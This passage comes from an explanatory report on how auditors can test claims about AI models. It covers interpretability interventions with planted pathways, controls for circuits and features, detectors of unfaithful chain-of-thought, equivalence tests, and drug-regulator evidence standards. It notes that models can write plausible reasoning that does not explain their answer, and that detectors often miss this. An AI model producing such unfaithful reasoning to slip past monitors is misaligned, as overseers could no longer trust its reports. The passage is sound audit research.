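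A shift away from natural states can also have harmful effects that the experiment doesn't reveal. In an extended version of the network, the same change leaves the answer at A in some contexts but changes it to a third class, C, in others where a natural class A state would not produce C. Grant and colleagues could train interventions to stay closer to natural states but had no principled way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones.

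### Pathways with a known answer

Liu and Chen made this checkable by planting pathways like the inactive unit in real language models. They used GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia, and Qwen2.5-7B, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she".

Liu and Chen planted 24 units in each model. These units switch on only when their input exceeds the highest level produced by any of the test sentences, so they do nothing on ordinary runs, but an intervention can set them off. Liu and Chen could also turn the units off and repeat the intervention. If an intervention had produced the expected answer, but the answer flipped back with the units off, the intervention had succeeded through the wrong mechanism. They ran about 1.4 million interventions in 928 configurations,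 which varied the model, the task, the place of the intervention and the type of pathway.

They then compared methods for picking out the wrong-mechanism successes. They scored each method by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success than to a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

Checking whether the altered state looked unusual did not reliably detect wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen measured the state's distance from the nearest natural state and from a flat surface fitted to the 30 nearest natural states (local PCA). Neither distance had an AUROC above 0.62. For "he" and "she" the AUROC ranged from 0.21 to 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can change the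 decision after a small alteration, while a genuine success often takes a larger one. An auditor couldn't just distrust the most natural-looking states instead, because the pattern was weaker or absent for "is" and "are" in the Pythia models.

The distances looked much better when Liu and Chen included interventions that had failed to produce the expected answer. With those included, the distances scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at flagging cases where the planted units supplied most of the decision. An auditor would greatly overestimate a distance measure's power if they validated it on all interventions but then used it to vet the successful ones that a developer presents as evidence.

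After the intervention, Liu and Chen's own method restricts every later unit to the range it covers in natural runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. The method worked well when the planted pathway pushed individual units outside their normal ranges. It worked much less well when Liu and Chen spread the pathway over 128 existing units and kept each one within its range, so that only the combination was unnatural. A variant that first moves the later activity towards nearby natural patterns helped in some models but not others.

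| Method | AUROC when single units leave their normal range | AUROC when only the combination is unnatural |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Restricting later units to their normal range | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Moving later activity towards natural patterns, then restricting it | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

Liu and Chen designed the pathways in the middle column to be visible to this kind of method and describe them as a sanity check, which makes the high scores there less impressive. For the pathways in the right-hand column, which they regard as an open problem, no method was reliably better than guessing for "he" and "she" in Qwen2.5-7B.

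Liu and Chen also found that searching for a successful intervention makes the problem worse. Distributed alignment search, a popular technique, learns which direction in a model's internal state to change to get the expected answer. When they ran it for "he" and "she" on models with the more visible pathways, 81 to 100 per cent of its successes came mainly from the planted units. A developer who submits the best intervention it could find may therefore be submitting an artifact. In GPT-2, penalising the search for producing unnatural later activity cut that share from nearly 100 per cent to under 5 per cent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 per cent to 87–89 per cent. They haven't tried the penalty on larger models.

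### Converting AUROC to power

An AUROC doesn't directly tell an auditor how many cases he would catch, because it averages over every possible threshold and he has to choose one. Suppose the suspicion scores of genuine and wrong-mechanism successes follow bell curves with the same spread. If he sets the threshold so that 5 per cent of genuine successes trigger a false alarm, the power is:

power = Φ(√2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645)

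Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ reverses the calculation.

| AUROC | Power with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% |
| 0.62 | 11% |
| 0.73 | 22% |
| 0.85 | 43% |
| 0.96 | 80% |

At its best, a measure of distance from natural states would still miss about nine in ten successes produced by the wrong mechanism. Even a method with an AUROC of 0.85 would miss more than half of them.

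The conversion is only a rough guide, since real scores may not follow bell curves and the result depends on which cases count as genuine. An auditor with planted cases can skip it and count detections at the threshold the audit will use. Liu and Chen did this when they looked for wrong mechanisms in models they hadn't modified. They flagged an intervention if restricting later units to their normal ranges removed more than the model's typical preference for an answer. This rule flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions of the standard kinds.

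The positive controls limit what we can conclude from that result. At the same threshold, the method caught 80 to 94 per cent of the planted cases in which units left their normal ranges, but at most 2.6 per cent of those in which each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. The unmodified models therefore rarely used pathways that push units out of their normal ranges, but we can infer almost nothing about how often they used the other kind.

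The low rates had one exception. When Liu and Chen barred the search from using the main direction that carries the answer in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of its 154 successes for "is" and "are" were suspicious. They call these 49 candidates because nobody planted the pathways, so the right answer is unknown.

### Negative controls for internal components

Researchers have used negative controls for claims about internal components for some years. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested circuits, which are small parts of a network that supposedly perform a task. To judge whether a connection in a circuit was necessary, they needed to know how much removing an unnecessary one changes the output. They added random paths to the circuit, assumed that these did nothing useful, and measured the effect of removing a connection from them. They also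 ran their tests on two circuits that programmers had built into a model by hand. Both passed all three of the strictest tests, which showed that the tests were possible to pass. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed two of these tests, one passed one, and two passed none.

A control should also disturb the model about as much as the real test does. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues looked for internal features that are active both when a model answers directly and when it answers after writing out its reasoning. Removing these shared features greatly reduced the probability of the answer, but removing a large part of any internal state might do that. As a control, they removed random features that were active only for the direct answer, chosen so that the total change was similar in size, and the probability barely moved.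 This held across five models and four sets of questions, so the size of the change probably doesn't explain the effect. However, two changes of equal size may not be equally unnatural, so the control doesn't rule out every artifact.

Some tests fail even simple negative controls. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines claims that a particular mapping translates one model's internal states into another's. One acceptance rule relied partly on a popular similarity measure that ignores the mapping, so scrambling the mapping doesn't change the measure's value. The rule accepted 12 of 20 deliberately broken or meaningless cases.

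But a test can reject every negative control and still be unreliable about the claims it accepts. The same paper trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of learned features, on two layers in each of two Pythia models. People usually interpret such a feature by what makes it active. The test accepted a feature's label if the feature was active before a given word more than four times as often as that word's overall frequency would predict. It rejected all 16 fake features, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real features. With only 16 cases, the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 17 per cent, even for fakes of the same kinds.

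The researchers then checked whether the features that passed did what their labels suggested. They tested 405 of the 600 most strongly associated features, since most of the others had too few examples. They removed each one and checked whether the model became worse specifically at predicting the labelled word. The removal test supported 45 per cent of these features, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were about as active but had different labels. Strong association was therefore informative, but more than half of the accepted labels tested this way lacked support.

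Either those labels were wrong or the removal test missed real effects. To find out, the researchers ran positive controls, using directions that should strongly affect the prediction of a chosen word. The removal test detected 90 per cent of them in the smaller Pythia model. In the larger model, removing such a direction often had the wrong relative effect, so the controls couldn't validate the test there.

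In the smaller model, the removal test supported 40 per cent of the accepted features and none of the matched controls. If the test detects 90 per cent of real effects and raises no false alarms, about 44 per cent of the labels were right in this sense (0.40 / 0.90). The true share could be higher, because the researchers chose positive controls with strong effects, and ordinary features may be harder to detect. A second test, which activated features where they were normally inactive, supported 65 per cent of them, and 70 per cent passed at least one of the two tests.

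### Detectors for written reasoning

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not explain the answer, though readers often assume it does, because a model can reach its answer by a shortcut and write something plausible to go with it. Researchers have built detectors meant to identify whether the written reasoning is faithful, and these detectors need testing too.

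*SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on detectors that edit the question or the reasoning and watch how the answer changes. Suppose one model uses its written reasoning, another doesn't, and both respond identically to every edit the detector can make. The detector must then give both models the same score, because it has the same information about each. More tests of the same kind won't distinguish them. The auditor needs a different kind of edit, or evidence from the model's internal states.

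They also tested six detectors on 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight models. Some of the tests changed the text in ways that shouldn't affect whether the reasoning is faithful, such as paraphrasing it, so a good detector should give the same verdict before and after. Five of the six changed their verdicts in 25 to 31 per cent of cases. The sixth, their own detector SIFT, did so in 10 per cent.

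Part of this instability came from random seeds, which set a detector's starting weights and the order of its training data, rather than from paraphrasing. Mohammad and colleagues trained each detector four times with different seeds and measured how often the copies disagreed. Seeds accounted for 23.2 of the 28.2 percentage points of instability in one detector, but for only 27 to 30 per cent of the instability in each of the other five, including SIFT. They conclude that over 80 per cent of the instability came from seeds, but their figures support this only for the first detector.

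Even 30 per cent matters to someone whose explanation is under audit. If a detector passes an explanation with one seed and fails it with another, the auditor learns little from either verdict. Mohammad and colleagues recommend training three or four copies and averaging their scores. Chance can affect other tests too. When Liu and Chen repeated one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66.

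SIFT is stable partly because it gives no verdict on 51 per cent of cases. When it had to give a verdict on every case, it was wrong about 32 per cent of the time. Its error rate fell to 20 per cent when it judged only the 45 per cent of cases it was best equipped to handle, and to 6 per cent when that share was reduced to 25 per cent.

Before the study, Mohammad and colleagues registered five predictions, and three of them failed:

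- They predicted that changes to the text would by themselves alter at least 25 per cent of verdicts. After they subtracted the effect of random seeds, the highest figure for any detector was 21.7 per cent.
- They predicted that SIFT would beat the best existing detector by at least 0.10 on a combined score for stability and sensitivity. It scored 0.72 against 0.67, and averaging several copies of an existing detector gave 0.71.
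- They predicted that SIFT could keep its error rate to 25 per cent while judging at least 60 per cent of cases. It managed only 50 per cent.

The comparison on the combined score may overstate SIFT's advantage. The published formula multiplies the score by the share of cases the detector judges, so a detector that judges 49 per cent of cases can't score above 0.49. The reported 0.72 therefore can't include the full penalty for declining to judge. When SIFT and an averaged detector each judged 70 per cent of cases, they scored 0.64 and 0.62, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

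The two successful predictions were that detectors would do worse on unfamiliar subjects, models and languages, and that they would often disagree with one another. One detector had an AUROC of 0.77 on familiar material, which would give a power of about 27 per cent at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. On reasoning in another language, its AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. An auditor therefore needs planted cases in the language and subject of the audit, even if the detector's developer has published error rates for other languages and subjects.

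## Testing that an effect is negligible when part of it may be artifact

Suppose the auditor has swapped the postcodes of some refused applicants and used controls to estimate how large an artifact the swaps could cause. He now has to decide whether the lender has shown that its model's reliance on postcode is negligible. An equivalence test, unlike an ordinary significance test, can show this if he allows for the artifact when he sets the limit the lender has to meet.

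### Why a non-significant effect proves little

A lender can't conclude that postcode has no effect just because the measured effect isn't significant. As Halsey (2025) explains in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a p-value can only count against the presumption of no effect, never for it. In the earlier example with 100 applicants, the true effect could easily have been zero or 0.05.

Researchers often report a non-significant result as if it showed no effect. Of the 278 claims based on non-significant results that *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* collected from abstracts, 174 (63 per cent) stated that there was no effect.

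Poor measurement also makes an ordinary test easier to pass. *Statistical method for the determination of equivalence of automated test procedures* points out that the usual t-test favours samples with large standard deviations, because noisy data make a difference harder to detect. A careful lender has the opposite problem, because the test can detect even a negligible effect. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* argues that a true effect nearly always exists, so a larger sample would probably have made a non-significant result significant. If postcode moved the average score by only 0.002, a test on 100,000 applicants would detect it almost 90 per cent of the time.

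Drug researchers tried to solve this by also requiring high power. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) describes the usual practice as testing for a difference at the 5 per cent level and requiring an estimated power of 80 per cent.

The lender's case shows why a non-significant result isn't enough, even from a test with 80 per cent power. Suppose the largest negligible effect is 0.03 and the standard deviation is 0.20, as before. The lender would need 349 applicants for 80 per cent power to detect an effect of that size, and the auditor would still wrongly clear one in five lenders whose true effect was 0.03. A lender that tested 10,000 applicants and measured an effect of 0.005 would fail because the effect is significant, even though the interval, from 0.001 to 0.009, is entirely below 0.03.

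### Schuirmann's two one-sided tests

The alternative that Schuirmann compared with this approach presumes that the effect is too large, and requires evidence that it isn't. Write m for the margin, D for the measured average effect and SE for its standard error. The auditor then takes these steps:

1. Fix m before seeing any results.
2. Test the presumption that the true effect is −m or lower. Reject it if (D + m) / SE is above 1.645.
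3. Test the presumption that the true effect is m or higher. Reject it if (m − D) / SE is above 1.645.
4. Conclude that the effect is negligible only if both tests reject.

The value 1.645 gives each test a 5 per cent error rate in large samples. Small samples need a slightly higher value.

Suppose the lender tests 400 applicants and measures an effect of 0.01 with a standard error of 0.01. The two test statistics are (0.01 + 0.03) / 0.01 = 4 and (0.03 − 0.01) / 0.01 = 2. Both exceed 1.645, so the lender passes.

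The auditor can reach the same verdict by checking whether the 90 per cent confidence interval lies wholly between −m and m. Here it runs from −0.006 to 0.026, which is inside ±0.03. He uses a 90 per cent interval because it leaves 5 per cent on each side, matching the two tests. Running two tests doesn't double the risk of a false clearance, because the true effect can't be both above 0.03 and below −0.03. At most one of the presumptions is true, and the lender rebuts a true presumption no more than 5 per cent of the time.

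The table shows how differently the two kinds of test treat the same results.

| Applicants | Measured effect | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Shown to be within ±0.03? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | −0.023 to 0.043 | No | No |
| 400 | 0.01 | −0.006 to 0.026 | No | Yes |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.004 to 0.036 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.007 to 0.013 | Yes | Yes |

The lender in the last row has the best evidence of all, yet it would fail an ordinary test.

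The margin can also be a ratio. *Addressing Power of Equivalence Tests for Statistical Fairness Assessments* applies the same rule to medical AI, with a margin of 0.80 to 1.25 for a relative risk.

### Adding the artifact bound

So far the test concerns D, but the lender's claim is about R, the reliance. Since D = R + A, the auditor needs a bound on the average artifact A. Suppose his controls suggest that it lies between −a and a. If the 90 per cent interval for D runs from L to U, the reliance could be anywhere from L − a to U + a. Requiring that wider range to lie inside the margin, or wholly outside it, gives these rules:

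| 90% interval for D | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Wholly between −(m − a) and m − a | Reliance is smaller than m |
| Wholly above m + a, or wholly below −(m + a) | Reliance is larger than m |
| Anywhere else | Unresolved |

The artifact bound makes both claims harder to prove. With a margin of 0.03 and a bound of 0.01, the interval has to lie inside ±0.02 to show that reliance is negligible, and entirely above 0.04 or entirely below −0.04 to show that it isn't. The lender that tested 400 applicants and measured 0.01 no longer passes, because its interval reaches 0.026.

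More data won't settle every case. If the true value of D is 0.03, the reliance could be anything from 0.02 to 0.04, and a larger sample will make the estimate of D more precise but won't narrow that range. If a is as large as m, no interval can fit inside ±(m − a), so no sample size can show that reliance is negligible.

The auditor may still be able to use the test if he knows which direction the artifact tends to take. In the earlier example with 20 reference models, the limits for the artifact were −0.007 and 0.047. That range is centred on 0.02, so he can subtract 0.02 from the measured effect and use half the width of the range, 0.027, as the bound *a*. This leaves 0.003 on each side, which is enough in principle, whereas using 0.047 in both directions would make *a* larger than *m*.

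Even then, the false-clearance rate could be as high as 10 per cent. The artifact has a 5 per cent chance of falling below its lower limit, which could hide real reliance, and the sample of applicants adds another 5 per cent risk. The auditor could halve both risks to bring the total back to 5 per cent, but the bound would then rise to 0.032, and no lender could pass.

### How many applicants the test needs

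The required sample size follows from the pass rule. Suppose the model ignores postcode and the swap causes no average artifact, so that the expected value of D is zero. The lender passes if the measured effect is no further from zero than:

(m − a) − z(1−α) · SE

Here α is the accepted risk of a false clearance, and z(p) is the value below which a share p of a standard bell curve lies. The measured effect could miss this range on either side. If the total chance of missing it is to be β, each side can have only β/2, which requires:

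(m − a) / SE = z(1−α) + z(1−β/2)

The standard error is the standard deviation (sd) divided by √n, so:

n = ((z(1−α) + z(1−β/2)) · sd / (m − a))²

For a 5 per cent false-clearance rate and 80 per cent power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. With a standard deviation of 0.20 and a margin of 0.03, the lender needs:

| Artifact bound (a) | Room left (m − a) | Applicants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 381 |
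| 0.01 | 0.02 | 857 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 3,426 |
| 0.025 | 0.005 | 13,703 |
| 0.03 or more | None | No number is enough |

Halving the gap between the expected measurement and the threshold for a negligible effect quadruples the sample needed. In the example where that gap is only 0.003, the lender would need about 38,000 applicants, so improving the controls would probably cost much less than testing more people.

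The formula is an approximation. *Exact calculation of power and sample size in bioequivalence studies* (Shen, Russek-Cohen and Slud, 2014) notes that these drug studies typically have fewer than 60 subjects and that there is no explicit formula for the test's power. With several hundred applicants, the approximation is good enough for planning.

The more serious limitation is that the table assumes the artifact averages zero. If the bound and the artifact are both 0.01, a lender that ignores postcode would have a little over a 40 per cent chance of passing with 857 applicants, and would need about 2,470 to reach 80 per cent. If both are 0.02, the expected value of D is 0.02, but the interval has to lie inside ±0.01. Such a lender will then almost certainly fail, and more data will make failure even more likely. A lender that ignores postcode can be confident of passing with enough data only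 if a is less than half of m.

Proving that the model relies on debt ratio is much easier if the effect is large. Suppose debt ratio has an average effect of 0.10, with the same standard deviation as before. To show with 80 per cent power that reliance exceeds 0.03, the lender needs 51 applicants if there is no artifact, 69 if the bound on the artifact is 0.01, and 99 if it is 0.02. An artifact that makes the postcode claim nearly impossible to prove may hardly affect the debt-ratio claim.

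### Illinois insurers and the reversed burden

In *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, Huang and Hooker (2026) used the two one-sided tests to audit whether 34 Illinois car insurers charged more in areas where most residents weren't white than in other areas with similar risk. They tested prices rather than explanations, but like this auditor, they had to choose where to put the burden of proof. They presumed that the price gap was at least as large as the regulator's tolerance, so the insurer had to show that it was smaller. They argue that the burden belongs on the firm when the firm controls the system.

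They used public data on quotes in 923 zip codes for the same imaginary driver, a 30-year-old schoolteacher with excellent credit and no accidents. They adjusted for the state's figures on insurance losses in each area and for whether the area was in Chicago. Each insurer could receive one of three verdicts:

- Pass, if the 90 per cent interval for the gap lay wholly within the tolerance.
- Fail, if it lay wholly outside.
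- Insufficient information, if the interval was too wide to tell. This doesn't count as a pass.

All 34 insurers failed. The estimated gaps ranged from $34 to $158 a year.

The verdicts depended heavily on the margin. To pass, an insurer needed a gap of no more than 5 per cent of the average premium ($18.51) and a price ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. Of the 34 insurers, 17 failed only because of the dollar limit. Their whole intervals were inside the ratio limit, so a regulator who used only the ratio would have passed half the insurers on the same evidence.

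The insurance industry has objected that the state's loss figures don't capture each insurer's own risks, so some of the gap might reflect real differences in risk. Under the artifact rule, the insurer with the smallest gap, whose interval starts at about $28, still fails only if unmeasured risk could explain less than about $10 of its gap. The insurer with the largest gap still fails unless unmeasured risk could explain at least $118.

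Huang and Hooker's main technical point is about standard errors. The usual formula for them in a regression assumes that prices vary randomly around the fitted line, with the same spread everywhere. But pricing software always quotes the same price for the same driver and address. Prices differ from the line because the line is too simple, and they may differ more in some areas than in others. Huang and Hooker therefore use a well-known correction, the "sandwich" estimator, which lets the spread vary. The corrected standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones. The price gaps were too large for the correction to change the verdicts, but it could easily change them in a closer case.

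The lender's model is deterministic too, so querying it twice with the same application adds no information. The uncertainty comes from which applicants the auditor sampled. If he averages the changes in their scores, the ordinary standard error measures this uncertainty correctly. He would need the correction if he used a regression to adjust for the other entries in their applications.

Huang and Hooker didn't reverse the burden of proof when they tested whether the loss figures stood in for race. They measured how much the estimated effect of those figures on price changed when they added an area's racial make-up to the regression. Under the standard formula, which treats the two regressions as independent although both use the same prices, no change was significant. Under the corrected formula, the change was significant for all 34 insurers. Huang and Hooker flagged the 16 whose effect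 changed by more than 10 per cent.

That test flags an insurer only if there is evidence against it. Huang and Hooker also compared only the estimated change, not its interval, with the 10 per cent threshold. Geico Indemnity's estimate was 10.2 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of roughly 8 to 13 per cent. Under the rule they used for price gaps, the verdict would have been "insufficient information".

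### Sixteen claims without a margin

Developers often compress language models to make them cheaper to run, for example by storing their weights with less precision. They may then claim that compression has a negligible effect on performance. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 such claims from research papers, model descriptions and software documentation. None stated a margin in advance. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a measured number. None came with the question-by-question results that a reader would need to check it.

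Singh therefore supplied a margin of two percentage points of accuracy and checked whether each developer had used enough test questions. Five of the sixteen claims came with too little information to check. Ten of the others were based on enough questions. The last, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, was based on 1,838. Singh's formula required between 1,364 and 4,328, depending on how often the compressed and original models disagreed, which the paper doesn't report.

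But Singh's formula gives too few questions. It assumes that the true difference is zero, yet uses z(1−β), or 0.842 for 80 per cent power. As the derivation above shows, it should use z(1−β/2), or 1.282, because the result can miss on either side. With Singh's numbers, the actual power is about 60 per cent. To reach 80 per cent, a developer needs about 1.39 times as many questions.

This changes only the GPTQ claim's classification. Its lowest requirement rises from 1,364 questions to about 1,890, so its 1,838 questions are too few throughout the range Singh considered. The other ten claims still have enough questions. The shortfall means only that the test had less than an 80 per cent chance of confirming the GPTQ claim if it was true, not that the claim is false.

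Singh also shows that average accuracy can hide differences between models. Among 1,707 comparisons between compressed and original models, 145 showed exactly the same accuracy for both. In 128 of those, the two models got different questions right, but the gains and losses cancelled out.

The same thing could happen in the postcode test. The lender's model always gives the same application the same score, so a standard deviation of 0.20 means that swapping postcodes does move individual scores. If those movements followed a bell curve centred on zero, about 62 per cent of applicants' scores would move by more than 0.10. The lender could still prove that the average effect was below 0.03.

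An auditor who cares about individual decisions should therefore set a second limit, such as one on the share of refusals that a swap would reverse. To be 95 per cent confident that this share is below 2 per cent, he would need to test 149 refused applicants and find no reversals. Some reversals may be artifacts, so this limit also needs an allowance for them.

### Justifying a margin

According to *baymedr*, a paper on software for analysing equivalence and similar trials, choosing the margin isn't a statistical question, and experts should choose it or follow regulatory guidelines. For an explanation, experts could start from what an effect as large as the margin would do to people.

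Suppose the lender refuses 10,000 applicants a year, and 4 per cent of them score between 0.50 and 0.53. If postcode added 0.03 to every score, 400 of them would have received a loan without that addition. If the margin were 0.01, an effect of that size would account for about 130 refusals, assuming the scores were evenly spread. Whoever sets the margin can then discuss how many such refusals are tolerable, which is easier to judge than a change of 0.03 in a score.

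The reasons the lender does give provide another check. If the weakest reason in its refusal notices typically moves the score by 0.04, it would be odd to call an effect of 0.03 negligible. Applicants would reasonably expect a factor that "did not matter" to have much less influence than one cited as a reason.

The auditor also has to decide which applicants the margin covers. Suppose the model adds 0.20 to the scores of people from one district, who make up a tenth of applicants, and ignores everyone else's postcode. The average effect is 0.02, so with enough data the lender could show it is below 0.03. A single margin for all applicants would therefore miss a large effect in one district, which is the case that matters most because postcode may stand in for ethnicity. The auditor should apply the margin separately to each district where he suspects a penalty, and he will need enough applicants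 from each.

Even a margin that sounds strict in percentage points may allow a large relative increase in errors. Gondara, Simkin and Devji (2024), in *A Clinical Trial Design Approach to Auditing Language Models in Healthcare Setting*, compared models with experts who classify pathology reports for a Canadian cancer registry. They set a margin of two percentage points in advance and calculated that they needed 1,506 reports. But they expected the experts to be right 98 per cent of the time, so a model could make nearly twice as many errors as the experts and still fall within the margin.

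A measured result can't serve as the margin. Singh once treated the largest difference each developer had reported as that developer's margin, which raised the number of claims with too few questions from one to five. Singh later withdrew this analysis, because a developer that measures a difference of 0.15 points hasn't promised that the true difference is below 0.15. Choosing the margin after seeing the results would be a mistake in the developer's favour, because a lender could always choose one just wide enough to pass.

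The lender may also want to widen the margin after seeing the artifact bound. If the bound is 0.04, the lender can't prove that reliance is below 0.03, and it may propose a margin of 0.06 instead. That is acceptable if it also changes its claim to say that postcode moves the average score by less than 0.06, and stops telling applicants that their postcodes did not matter.

### Reporting the smallest margin the data support

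Someone could still object that any margin is arbitrary. Even if everyone agrees that an effect of 0.10 matters and an effect of 0.001 doesn't, nothing makes 0.03 a better margin than 0.025, and a lender may pass with one and fail with the other.

One reply is to report the smallest margin with which the lender would have passed. Ferrara (2026) did this in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, which tested whether eight language models could tell when their internal states had been altered. Ferrara altered the states during some runs and asked the models whether anything had changed. In a much larger test of two of the models, with 11,216 pairs of altered and unaltered runs, their answers had an AUROC of about 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing. Ferrara then calculated the smallest margin the data would support at the 5 per cent level, 0.0011 above or below 0.5, rather than choosing one. Readers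 can judge whether an advantage that small could matter.

For the postcode claim, the calculation is:

smallest supported margin = the larger of |L| and |U|, plus a

Here L and U are again the ends of the 90 per cent interval for D. With 400 applicants, a measured effect of 0.01 and an artifact bound of 0.01, the result is just under 0.037, so the lender could say that postcode moves the average score by less than 0.037, assuming the artifact is no larger than 0.01. With 10,000 applicants and the same measured effect, the result would be about 0.023. The result can never fall below the artifact bound, so a reader can see how much of the remaining doubt comes from the test.

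This answers the objection only in part. A regulator who has to pass or fail the lender still needs a limit, and should set it before seeing the figure. But people who disagree about the limit can at least see whether their disagreement affects the verdict. With a figure of 0.012, for example, the lender would pass whether the limit was 0.025 or 0.03.

The smallest margin can also look more precise than it is. The software couldn't interpret some of the two models' answers, and Ferrara left out the pairs containing them. Counting these answers as reports of no change would have moved another performance measure, on which guessing scores zero, from 0.0039 to −0.1217. Ferrara acknowledges that this shift is about 32 times the original estimate. The reported margin covers sampling uncertainty but not the much larger uncertainty about how to score the answers.

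The margin also applies only to the answers Ferrara measured. One model gave the same yes-or-no answer in every run that Ferrara could score, but it reported less confidence when its states had been altered. That difference gave an AUROC of 0.647. Similarly, a lender could show that postcode has almost no effect on its refusal scores even if postcode affects the interest rates it offers. The lender's claim should therefore name the output that the auditor tested.

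## What drug and device regulators make developers prove

Drug and device companies have had to prove their claims to regulators for decades, and regulators have developed rules for setting margins and for handling tests that might not have been able to detect anything. Auditors of AI explanations can borrow many of these rules, but they have no randomized trial and no settled standard of comparison, and the developer can change the model overnight.

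### Safety in 1938, effectiveness in 1962

In 1937, a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred Americans. The next year, Congress required companies to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe before they sold it. But if the agency raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days, the company could sell the drug without a decision from the agency. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to wait for approval and to prove that the drug worked, as well as that it was safe.

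The law calls this proof "substantial evidence". It must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", according to FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026). Qualified experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from those investigations that the drug does what its label claims. An investigation is well controlled if it can separate the drug's effect from everything else that might make patients seem better, such as natural recovery or the placebo effect.

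The lender's auditor has the same problem when he tries to separate the model's reliance on postcode from an artifact of the test. A drug trial assigns patients at random, so the two groups are alike on average, and gives one group a placebo, so both have the experience of being treated. The auditor doesn't need random assignment, because he can score the same applicant with two different postcodes. But he has no placebo, which here would be a negative control that is just as unnatural to the lender's model as the new postcode.

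The auditor's reference models, which he trained so that they had nothing to learn from postcodes, are more like what drug researchers call an external control, a group of patients from outside the trial. FDA warns that such comparisons often have a high potential for bias. It accepts them in some cases, such as when the outside patients are very similar, the outcome is objective and measured in the same way, and the effect is too large for bias to explain fully. The auditor can meet the first two conditions fairly well by training the reference models on the lender's own data and testing them with the same software. The third requires a large effect, so it can help the lender support a claim that its model relies heavily on debt ratio, but not a claim that postcode has hardly any effect.

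### From two trials to one

For decades, the FDA generally interpreted the 1962 law as requiring at least two successful trials, according to Steinbrook's (2026) *Outrage of the Month* column for the consumer group Public Citizen. In 1997, Congress allowed the agency to accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence".

The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5 per cent chance of passing a trial, or 1 in 40. If the drug has to pass two independent trials, the chance is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. This assumes that the company runs only two trials. If it ran five and could submit any two successes, the chance would be about 1 in 170. FDA therefore considers all relevant trials, and a good trial that rules out a meaningful effect can cast doubt on the successful ones.

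In February 2026, two FDA leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the new default (Prasad and Makary, 2026). They accept the arithmetic but argue that it matters most when companies test substances at random. Companies now often know how a drug works in the body and can check whether it changes the right blood markers before they run a large trial. A major trial can cost $30 million to $150 million, and a second one adds little if both use a poor comparison or an unsuitable measure of success. Prasad and Makary say FDA may still ask for more trials if a drug's mechanism is vague or nonspecific, the outcome is short-term or indirect, or the trial has some other weakness.

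The FDA's shift to single pivotal trials was smaller than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that the most common number of studies supporting a new drug fell to one in 2017. Former commissioner Robert Califf said in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) that more than half of approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence. He thought the other factors Prasad and Makary listed were reasonable, but that a short journal article left too little room to explain the policy.

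Other critics objected to how the agency made the change. Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asked what data the decision was based on and whether the agency had consulted anyone. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly led the agency's drug centre, said the policy and the way it became public were among his reasons for leaving. Steinbrook asked whether an opinion article was official policy or only the view of two officials who might soon be gone.

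Both have since left their posts, but in June 2026 the agency issued a revised draft guidance that makes the policy more official. The draft describes two ways to rely on a single trial. The company can support an ordinary trial with strong evidence from elsewhere, such as trials of the same drug in a closely related disease, or it can run one "highly persuasive" trial and support it with early-phase research. The law firm Arnold & Porter thinks this could shift the burden to FDA to justify asking for a second trial (*FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness*, 2026).

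As of December 2026, the 1997 law is unchanged, and FDA's website lists the new guidance as a draft, "not for implementation". The trade press already writes about a "one-trial approval standard", as in Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. But the policy may change. Kyle Diamantas, who led the agency after Makary, retreated from policies Makary had issued in journal articles, according to *Diamantas backtracks on Makary's policies issued in journal articles* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. Diamantas is now leaving too, and Sara Brenner is to return as acting commissioner, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*.

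### Would an audit need a second test?

The draft guidance makes the required strength of evidence depend partly on how likely the drug was to work before the trial. Suppose each trial has a 90 per cent chance of detecting a drug that works. The share of successful drugs that are actually ineffective would be:

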